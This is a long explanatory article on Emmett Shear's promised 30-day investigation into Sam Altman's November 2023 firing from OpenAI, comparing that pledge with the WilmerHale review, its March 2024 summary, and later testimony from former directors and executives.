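# Emmett Shear's promised 30-day investigation of Sam Altman's firing, and the WilmerHale review

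## What did Emmett Shear promise, and why?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and a co-founder, with almost no explanation. Two days later it made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive. Early on Monday 20 November, Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to produce a full report on the events that led to that point. Shear left within days, when Altman got his job back. A committee of a new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. Whether that review kept Shear's promise depends a good deal on what he promised, and news outlets disagreed about that from the first day.

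### The board and the firing

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It needed far more money than a charity could raise, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment, with a cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control. Investors who supply that much capital would normally expect some say over the business, but OpenAI's had none (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had put in billions of dollars and had no seat on the board. *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?* (Henshall, 2023) reports that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" under its charter was to humanity, and that its website advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit still controls the business, though a reorganisation in October 2025 gave investors ordinary shares (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

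In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* traced this even split to the departure that March of another director, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The split meant that the outsiders needed only one insider's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever sided with them, and the four (called the "prior board" once a new one had replaced them) removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the company the same day.

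OpenAI (2023) gave the official reason for the firing in one sentence of its announcement. After a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board in doing its job. They no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example of a misleading statement and did not say what he had been less than candid about. OpenAI declined to answer when reporters asked, according to an Associated Press story carried by the Macau Daily Times, *OpenAI’s new CEO says he’s launching investigation into Altman’s firing*.

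### The third chief executive in three days

The board first replaced Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was out of the job before the weekend ended. Press reports said she was negotiating to bring Altman and Brockman back, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in a central role, and VentureBeat described her as an alleged ally of Altman. The directors looked for someone else, and according to Gizmodo, several technology executives reportedly turned the job down, including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI.

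Text messages from that weekend became public in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In an exchange quoted by The Verge Today, *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026), Murati told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it would not be her. When Altman asked who it would be, she answered, "New guy is rando twitch guy."

Shear co-founded Justin.tv, the live-video site from which Twitch grew. He stayed on as chief executive after Amazon bought Twitch for $970 million in 2014, and resigned in March 2023 after the birth of a son. He became a part-time partner at the start-up incubator Y Combinator in 2011, and Altman was its president from 2014 to 2019. Shear had also spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI and argued for slowing its development. Fox Business, in *What to know about OpenAI's new interim CEO Emmett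 Shear*, quoted him putting the probability of doom between 5 and 50 per cent. Given these views, his appointment made it natural to suspect that Altman had been fired over safety.

Sutskever gave staff the news on Sunday night. Shear said he had received the call that day and thought about it for "just a few hours".

### The post of 20 November

Shear posted his plan on X at 1 a.m. Pacific time. An archived copy of the post (Shear, 2023) matches the full text that Axios reprinted in *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* word for word, including a missing "of".

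On his first day as chief executive, Shear wrote that the partnership with Microsoft was strong and that OpenAI would go on serving its customers. He also criticized how the directors who had just hired him had removed Altman. It was clear, he wrote, that the "process and communications" around the removal had been "handled very badly", and that this had "seriously damaged our trust".

What he offered in response was a "three point plan for the next 30 days":

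- He would hire an independent investigator to examine "the entire process leading up to this point" and produce "a full report".
- He would go on speaking to as many employees, partners, investors and customers as he could, take notes, and "share the key takeaways". He had already spent the Sunday talking to the board, some large partners and staff.
- He would reform the management and leadership team "in light of recent departures". Brockman and several senior researchers had left on the Friday.

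Shear said he would make changes in the organisation depending on what he learned, including "pushing strongly for significant governance changes" if necessary. This was the strongest line in the post, because the board governed OpenAI. But Shear was not a director, and because the nonprofit controlled the company, its chief executive could push for such changes but not order them. The investigation had the same problem, since the investigator would have been examining directors who could dismiss Shear, the person paying for the work. Shear did not say who would choose the investigator, what records the directors would have to hand over, or who would receive the findings, so the investigator's independence was still only an intention.

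Shear's wording describes a wider inquiry than most of the coverage suggested. "The entire process" covers how the four directors reached their decision, what evidence they had, whom they warned and what they told the staff afterwards. "Up to this point" arguably extends the inquiry to the failed weekend talks, the replacement of Murati and Shear's own appointment. Shear did not propose to investigate whether Altman had misled the board, though an investigator would have had to examine that because it was the official ground for the firing. The only fault Shear named in the post was the handling of the removal, and he wrote that he had nothing but respect for what Altman and the team had built. An inquiry on those terms would have examined the board at least as much as Altman.

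In a second postscript, Shear addressed the suspicion that the board had fired Altman over safety. He wrote that he had "checked on the reasoning" before accepting the job. He said the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" but for an entirely different reason. He also wrote that he would have been crazy to accept the position if the directors had opposed selling products based on OpenAI's models.

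The postscript is useful evidence because Shear had spoken to the directors and had no obvious wish to play safety down. Still, it is second-hand, and it rules out only a disagreement over safety. The board could still have fired Altman for withholding information, even if some of that information had to do with safety. Shear also had reason to reassure staff and investors, who feared that the board meant to stop selling products. He did not say what the board's reasoning was, and within hours people were asking him in the replies ("What was it then?").

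### Thirty days for what?

News outlets drew on the same post but differed on what Shear had promised to do within 30 days. The Associated Press reported that he would hire an investigator to look into the ouster "and write a report within 30 days". Reuters, in *OpenAI's interim CEO pledges probe into Altman's exit, reform management*, said he would hire an investigator and reform management over the next 30 days, but gave no date for a report. The Hill, in *New OpenAI CEO investigating Sam Altman firing*, said he would launch an investigation in his first 30 days. Silicon UK, in *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*, linked the 30 days to the changes he planned to make.

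The Associated Press's version has some support. Shear put the hiring and the report in a single item of a plan "for the next 30 days". He also made his organisational changes depend on what the plan turned up and intended to introduce them "over the 30 day period", which would be hard if the investigation were still going on. But he meant to introduce the changes "as they become clear", which allows for acting on partial findings, and he warned that real progress on many of the key concerns might take longer than a month. The plan's other two items, talking to people and rebuilding a management team, also have no natural end date.

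Shear probably promised only to have an investigator at work within 30 days. He seems to have hoped for a report in that time but did not quite promise one. The 30 days ended on 20 December 2023.

Shear also did not promise to publish the "full report", or say whether the public, the staff or even the board would receive it. In the next item of the plan, by contrast, he undertook to share the main points of his conversations. His first postscript also suggests that he meant to keep some things private. He explained that he was posting in public because he thought it in the general public interest to know "in this case", and that people should not expect all future internal communications to be made public. Many readers no doubt assumed that they would see the report, which was understandable given the tone of the post, but he had not said they would. He did not use the word "written" either,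 though a full report generated by an investigator would presumably be written.

### Why people wanted an investigation

By the time Shear posted, OpenAI's own people had given several accounts of the firing that did not fit together well. The board cited a lack of candour. According to Platformer, Sutskever suggested at a staff meeting that the removal had been necessary to make sure OpenAI built artificial general intelligence "that benefits all of humanity", which some employees took as a hint that Altman had been moving too fast. Then on Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo, which Axios printed in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that he could "say definitively" that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices,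 and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

That memo deserves less weight than its confident tone suggests. Lightcap was not a director, and he ruled out explanations in the same message that told staff the leadership was still talking to the board to "better understand the reasons and process" behind the decision. Still, Platformer judged that his statements, together with Shear's, all but exonerated Altman, and that the remaining explanation, an unspecified miscommunication, did not make sense as a reason for removing the head of a company worth as much as $90 billion. There were more substantial possibilities. For instance, Altman had been seeking money for a separate AI-chip company, and Platformer asked what he had told the board about his outside ventures, and when. The people who knew were not answering. Even Nadella reportedly could not get an explanation,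 according to Gizmodo, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

The employees made their complaint in an open letter to the board, which became public later that Monday. *Over 70% staff of OpenAI demands Board to resign* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023) reproduces the full text. The employees wrote that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations, despite many requests for specific facts. They also accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and of telling the leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They said they might all leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman and Brockman a new research unit and had assured OpenAI's staff that there were jobs for everyone.

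The word "written" matters because it could reconcile the letter with Murati's texts to Altman, in which she reported that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She signed the letter anyway. Her texts and the letter could both be accurate if the board explained itself aloud to one or two people and put nothing on paper that anyone else could check. A full report from an outsider was a sensible remedy for that problem.

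The staff wanted every director to resign, two new lead independent directors (they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd), and Altman and Brockman reinstated. They did not ask for an investigation. Early counts put the signatures at about 500. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that 747 of the 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed by the end of Monday. Sutskever, who had apologised that morning for his part in the firing, was among them.

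The letter came after Shear's post, so it cannot have prompted the pledge, but it showed how little the pledge had gained him. Investors were exploring legal action to force the board to reverse course, and one of the earliest, Vinod Khosla, had called on Shear to quit by Monday afternoon. Late that night, less than a day after Shear announced his 30-day plan, Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way over "mutually acceptable options" and would resume in the morning.

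## What happened to the pledge when Altman came back?

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday 21 November that Altman would return as chief executive, so Shear lost the job less than two days after posting his plan. The directors who had removed Altman still obtained an independent investigation as part of the deal that let Altman return. The new board then took over the investigation and hired its own lawyers.

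### Shear's part in the talks

Shear seems to have spent much of his short tenure without a proper explanation of the firing. During the talks, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that even he did not know the board's reasons. He had told people close to OpenAI that he did not plan to stay "if the board can't clearly communicate to him its reasoning". Horetski quoted that passage in *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI*, on the gaming news site Dexerto, under a headline saying Shear would leave unless the board could prove Altman's wrongdoing. That is a stronger demand than the one Bloomberg reported, which the directors could have met by explaining their reasoning to Shear, without having to provide evidence of wrongdoing.

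Either version is hard to reconcile with Shear's postscript, where he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* inferred that he had accepted knowing nothing about the company's biggest problem, which goes too far if the postscript was honest. Perhaps the directors told him on the Sunday what the dispute was not about, and he then asked for particulars and did not get them. Investors and executives had the same experience, according to a long account of the negotiations on the site Today in the Markets, which relied on unnamed participants. If the directors would not explain themselves to the chief executive they had just hired, an investigator working for him might not have learned much more.

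Shear had some influence on the outcome. One person told Today in the Markets that he played a key role in the talks, and Altman later publicly thanked him for a "key and constructive role in helping us reach this outcome". Neither said what he did. Altman's message also thanked nearly everyone else, including the directors who had fired him, so it is modest evidence of Shear's influence.

When Shear left, he posted that he was deeply pleased with the outcome and had worked intensely for about 72 hours to reach it. The post did not mention the investigation. He wrote that he had not been sure at the start what the right path would be, and that this one "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". Gizmodo counted 55 hours and 32 minutes in office and treated the 72 as rounding up.

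### How an inquiry became a term of the deal

Altman's team originally wanted him reinstated and every director gone, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. An unnamed person familiar with the talks told the Associated Press that the directors did not want the company to collapse or its staff to leave for Microsoft (*OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). But the source said they would not all resign, did not want Altman and Brockman back on the board, and objected to new directors who might not stand up to the two men.

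Sutskever had changed sides on the Monday, which left D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Today in the Markets that the three negotiated together and secured an independent investigation and assurances that Altman would not rejoin the board. Platformer reported two further concessions: D'Angelo kept his seat, and the outgoing directors got a say in who joined the new board. In return, Altman got his job back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat.

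Text messages in court filings from 2026 show that Altman proposed to Microsoft a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but without a seat, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, worried that Summers was "so mercurial". Altman answered that he would accept him given their conversations, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Taylor and Summers, who later chose the investigators, were therefore people Altman had proposed, though the outgoing directors also had to agree to their appointment.

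OpenAI did not mention an investigation when it announced the deal. In the post that Fortune (2023) quoted, the company described an "agreement in principle" and named the three directors, and it added that the parties were still working out the details. For the first week, then, the public knew of the inquiry only from unnamed sources, and their descriptions of its subject differed:

- The Associated Press described an investigation into Altman and the events that led to his removal.
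- Verdict, a business technology site, cited a Bloomberg report that Altman had agreed to an internal investigation into the conduct that led to his firing.
- Today in the Markets described an investigation into the events of the past week.

An investigation could examine Altman's conduct, to determine whether the directors had good grounds for firing him, or the events of the preceding week, including how the directors handled the firing. Each side could agree to "an investigation" while hoping for a different one, and that vagueness may have made the term easier to accept.

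We can only infer why the three directors wanted an inquiry. One person with direct knowledge of their position said they were legally constrained in what they could say during the negotiations, and they were losing the public argument badly. They could at least have shown their evidence to an investigator in confidence.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, relayed a report by The Information that Altman and Brockman had given up their board seats and that Altman had agreed to an internal investigation. Marcus thought this suggested "that something real happened" and did not fit the story of a clumsy board. The concessions show that the directors still had some leverage after nearly the whole staff had turned against them. They are weaker evidence about Altman's conduct, since he would also have agreed to an inquiry if he expected it to clear him, particularly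 if he got his job back first.

The clearest link between the deal and Shear's pledge is an Associated Press report that the independent investigation "announced earlier this week, will continue". The report cited the same person who had described the directors' position. This person must have meant Shear's investigation, because it was the only one announced that week. It is less clear what there was to continue, since nobody had yet named an investigator.

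### From the new board to WilmerHale

Ten days after the firing, Platformer reported that the new board would commission the investigation, but that it was not yet known whom the board would ask. Platformer added that nobody had promised to publish the results.

Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that Altman formally returned on Wednesday 29 November. That day OpenAI itself confirmed the inquiry for the first time, in messages to staff from Altman and Taylor that it also published. Altman wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would be "overseeing an independent review of recent events", whereas Taylor wrote that the board would convene "an independent committee" to oversee it. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, Altman said of the review, "I very much welcome that." He repeatedly declined to say why the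 board had fired him.

Taylor said in an update on 8 December that the committee running the inquiry consisted of himself and Summers. A concession had kept D'Angelo on the board, but he was not on the committee. Taylor did not explain why, but the reason is fairly obvious, since D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman and a review of that vote would have to examine him.

According to the same update, the committee interviewed several leading law firms and selected Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. OpenAI later called this body the Special Committee and said it retained the firm on 8 December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) likewise credited the choice to Taylor and Summers. Both lawyers were senior partners in New York. Sahni, a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan, was about to become the firm's managing partner, according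 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023).

There is no sign in any of this that Shear appointed an investigator himself. He had promised to, and Business Post's *New OpenAI boss Emmett Shear to probe 'badly handled' Altman exit* reported on the Monday that he would. But nobody at OpenAI ever named a person or firm he had engaged, and the committee would have had little reason to interview several firms if it had inherited an investigator from him. He may have made inquiries in private, but if so, they had no public result.

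Taylor and Summers have also described the review as their own initiative. In May 2024 they replied in The Economist to criticism from Toner and McCauley, a reply Reuters covered in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They wrote that commissioning an external review was the first step they took after the former board asked them to serve. They did not present it as a promise inherited from Shear or a condition set by the outgoing directors.

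### The pledge and the review side by side

| | Shear's pledge | WilmerHale review |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Shear, as interim chief executive | The Special Committee (Taylor and Summers) |
| Subject | The "entire process" up to 20 November 2023 | Events concerning the removal of Altman and Brockman on 17 November 2023 |
| Deadline | 30 days for the hiring, and possibly for the report | None announced; Taylor expected a "timely" review |
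| Actual dates | No appointment | Hiring on 8 December 2023, after 18 days; result on 8 March 2024, after 109 days |
| Form | "A full report" | Several briefings to the Special Committee |
| Publication | No promise either way | A short summary |

The directors Shear planned to investigate could have dismissed him. That weakness was gone once the committee, rather than Shear, commissioned the review, because by December three of the four directors had left the board and the fourth was not on the committee. But Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman, which raised a different question about independence.

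The investigation Shear promised and the WilmerHale review overlapped in subject but differed in scope. Shear wrote about process, which Business Post took to mean how the board had carried out and communicated the removal. He also seemed to include the weekend after it. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI described a review centred on the removal itself, in which WilmerHale also evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the prior board and others that the firm had identified. The review therefore covered more of the background to the firing than Shear's wording did, and possibly less of its aftermath.

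Whether the review was late depends on what the 30 days covered. If Shear meant only to have an investigator at work by 20 December, the Special Committee met his deadline with 12 days to spare. If he meant to have a report by then, as the Associated Press understood him, the result came 79 days late, as a summary. But the Special Committee had never adopted the deadline.

The deal also changed the order of events. Shear had intended to learn what happened and then decide what to change at OpenAI, but Altman went back to work before the investigation. Platformer pointed out at the time that it was unclear what an investigator would have to find to justify removing him again, especially to a staff that supported him almost unanimously. When the review ended, the Special Committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision of 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. OpenAI announced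 on the same day that Altman would rejoin the board, so the assurance the three directors had won about his board seat lasted less than four months.

Despite these differences, the investigation Shear promised was not dropped. The outgoing directors bargained for one the day after he promised it, a person close to the talks described it as the same one, and an outside firm was at work within three weeks. People who think the pledge was simply dropped can point to most of those differences and to the rest of Shear's plan, which did lapse. He had meant to rebuild the management team after Friday's departures, but Brockman and three senior researchers came back and Murati returned to her old post. He had also promised to share the main points of his conversations with staff and partners, and there is no sign that he did.

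WilmerHale's review matched Shear's pledge only in part. Shear had promised a full report, but in their statements of 29 November and 8 December, Altman and Taylor promised a "review" and did not use the word "report". By then, nobody in charge at OpenAI had promised one. On 20 December, the day Shear's 30 days ran out, Bloomberg Law described whether WilmerHale would write a report as a key question. Taylor's spokeswoman told the reporter that she had nothing to offer "at this point", and WilmerHale declined to comment.

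## What did the WilmerHale review examine and find?

On Friday 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had finished its review. Over three months, the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. It had also evaluated "various corporate actions", which OpenAI did not list. The Special Committee said it had given the firm the resources and authority it needed, and that many employees and both current and former directors had cooperated. A private law firm cannot force anyone to talk, and OpenAI did not name the interviewees or say whether anyone had refused.

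The Special Committee, rather than WilmerHale, made the findings public, in a March 2024 summary published alongside the announcement. The findings take up little more than 200 words of that summary. Each statement that "WilmerHale found" something is therefore the client's account of what its lawyers concluded, and much of its meaning depends on the client's choice of words.

### The findings

The main finding was that a "breakdown in trust" between the prior board and Altman led to the firing. The committee did not say who was to blame for the breakdown, or whether the directors had good reason to distrust him. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out the same day that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it had led to a dismissal.

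WilmerHale also examined the directors' announcement of 17 November and concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". So the firm found that the directors' stated reason, Altman's lack of candour, was their real one. They could still have been mistaken about him, but the finding helps them a good deal because people had spent months guessing at a hidden motive.

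According to the summary, several of those guesses were wrong because the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. The list resembles the one in Lightcap's memo to staff the day after the firing. It does not include what Altman told the board, which was the directors' complaint.

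WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors carried out the firing. It found that they acted on an "abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no warning, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond to their concerns. They believed that removing him would ease "internal management challenges" and did not expect it to destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review also concluded the board "acted in good faith", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The written summary does not include that phrase.

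This criticism is slightly at odds with the finding that the announcement was accurate, because the directors had claimed in it to have followed a "deliberative review process". WilmerHale's finding may have covered only what the announcement said about the decision and the reasons for it, or the directors may have deliberated at length among themselves without investigating much.

The last two findings, given in one sentence, were that the board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These are compatible because the first concerns what the directors were allowed to do and the second what they were obliged to do. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, but it has to do so only in extreme cases. WilmerHale judged that Altman's conduct left the board free to fire him or keep him, and the committee reported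 no view from the firm on which was the better decision. Gerut read the sentence as a finding that the board should not have fired Altman, which goes beyond its wording.

### Was Altman cleared?

*OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) says in its first sentence that Altman was cleared of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". That sentence is fair, but the headline is unfair without the qualification. It encouraged readers to see the result as an acquittal, as many did.

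The review did not clear Altman of the directors' charge that he had not been candid with the board. The committee reported no finding on whether he had been. WilmerHale's conclusion that his conduct did not mandate removal does not show that the firm found no lies, because the committee did not say what standard the firm had applied, and a board can decide to keep a chief executive who has misled it.

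WilmerHale found that worries about OpenAI's finances or safety practices had not motivated the directors to fire Altman. Gerut wrote that the summary put to rest speculation that Altman had been "up to something nefarious", but the committee did not report whether the finances or safety practices were in good order.

The warmest praise for Altman came from the new board. The Special Committee endorsed his rehiring and expressed its "full confidence" in him and Brockman. Taylor added that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that the two were the right leaders. The directors knew the findings when they made that judgment, which gives it some weight, but OpenAI did not attribute the judgment to the law firm.

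### The changes of March 2024

Altman rejoined the board on the basis of the review. Gerut reported that Brockman would too, but OpenAI's announcement mentioned a seat only for Altman. The board also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The four additions expanded the board from three members to seven and gave it its first women in almost four months.

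OpenAI presented the new directors as people with experience running global organisations and dealing with regulators. None was known for work on AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, later testified that this had worried her about the replacement directors, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

The board adopted new corporate governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. It also set up an anonymous reporting hotline for employees and contractors and created more board committees, including one to oversee the company's mission and strategy. OpenAI did not say whether WilmerHale had recommended any of these changes, but the hotline and the conflicts policy fit complaints that later became public. Executives had been taking their concerns about Altman to directors in private, and his business interests had surprised some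 directors.

Altman told reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained that people "with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company. He also apologised for a dispute with a former director, presumably Toner, saying he could have handled it "with more grace and care".

### What the former directors said in 2024

Toner gave her first long interview on the subject on 28 May 2024, after the review had closed. For years, she said on The TED AI Show, Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and "in some cases" told outright lies. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported two examples:

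- Nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said.
- In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, at a time when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

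Toner said all four directors who fired Altman had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". This is also a "loss of trust", but one she blamed on Altman. She also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, which agrees with the summary. Her account fills in what the Special Committee left out and contradicts none of the reported findings, though she plainly thought Altman's conduct justified removing him.

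Two days before the interview came out, Toner and McCauley had written in The Economist that they stood by their decision. They cited the board's duty to provide "independent oversight" and protect the company's mission, Reuters reported. They also wrote that senior leaders had privately complained to the board of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman.

Taylor and Summers rejected these claims in their reply. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, and that they regretted that Toner kept returning to issues the review had examined thoroughly. They also wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This suggests that the launch mattered less than Toner implied, but it does not contradict the claim that the directors heard about it on Twitter. Altman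 was also dealing with a new board after the old one had fired him for lacking candour, so his openness is weak evidence of how he had treated the old board.

Taylor and Summers also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of" AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called this a straw man because the prior board had never claimed to be acting on an immediate safety issue. He was right about that, since the board's stated concern was candour. Taylor and Summers had also overstated the finding, as the summary mentioned only "product safety or security".

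### What the witnesses said under oath

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable purpose. In 2025, lawyers deposed most of the people involved in the firing, and a jury in Oakland heard the evidence in spring 2026. The jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk owns a competitor, and his lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty. But the witnesses were under oath, and they gave far more detail than the Special Committee had.

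Toner testified that the directors fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She repeated her claim about ChatGPT, and the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quoted her as saying she was "used to" the board not being informed about things. Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported her, saying the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with directors (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

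McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lying, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Her evidence, like Toner's, explains why the board lost trust in Altman and is consistent with the finding that the board had announced its real reasons.

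Sutskever's testimony is the most surprising, because he changed sides within three days of the firing. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a document, at the board's request, on Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". The document was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The directors therefore had the kind of written evidence that employees accused them in an open letter of never providing, but did not show it to the staff.

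The document is consistent with the finding that the board made no full inquiry, because one of the directors who voted to fire Altman had compiled it and nobody had put the allegations to Altman. The year of reflection is also compatible with an abridged timeframe, since WilmerHale was describing how the board carried out its decision. Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Sutskever called the attempt a "Hail Mary", a last, desperate effort. He said he later backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction, which is not a retraction of the allegations.

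Much of Sutskever's material reportedly came from Murati. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes screenshots and text message records she gave him. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had significantly advanced the board's own concerns. In her deposition, Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", pitted executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief. She had complained to Altman as early as September 2022, in a document about "constant panic" and shifting priorities.

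But Murati called her concerns "completely management related". She said she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her evidence best fits the "internal management challenges" in the summary. It also gives some support to the finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, because she had serious complaints about him but did not want him removed.

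Four witnesses told broadly the same story, but their accounts were not independent, because Murati gave information to Sutskever and both influenced Toner and McCauley. The witnesses also had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their board seats, and Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies. But Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging the company.

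### The question of safety

Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety procedures, and this is where the later accounts come closest to contradicting the summary. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two cases. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to the GPT-4 model, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. (The same article says they were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it.)

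A third case comes from Murati, who testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman allegedly misled an executive here rather than the board, so the case helps explain the firing only if the directors knew about it. They may well have known, given how much Murati had passed to Sutskever.

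A director who doesn't believe a product is dangerous can still object to being misled about its safety review, on the grounds that a board cannot supervise a company whose chief executive misreports what its safety committees decided. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, made a similar point. Asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said that it needed none, he said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. On this view, all three cases belong under "loss of trust", and the summary can be right that concerns about product safety did not cause the firing.

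The distinction is real, but it is hard to believe the directors kept the two entirely apart. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counted the release of GPT-4 in India among the "red flags" that led to the firing. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. During the weekend of the firing, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was writing in the middle of the night and paraphrasing people she disagreed with, so her text is limited evidence of their views.

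This evidence suggests that at least some of the directors distrusted Altman partly because of what OpenAI was trying to build. That does not contradict a finding about "product safety", if the phrase is read narrowly. It is much harder to reconcile with Taylor and Summers's claim about "any kind of" safety concern, unless their word "necessitated" is read strictly, so that a concern could contribute to the firing without making it necessary.

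### Altman's answers

When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer listed the four witnesses who had called Altman dishonest or misleading. Altman said he disagreed with them. Wang reported him as saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board." He also denied having fostered a toxic culture of lying (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When the lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been "some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

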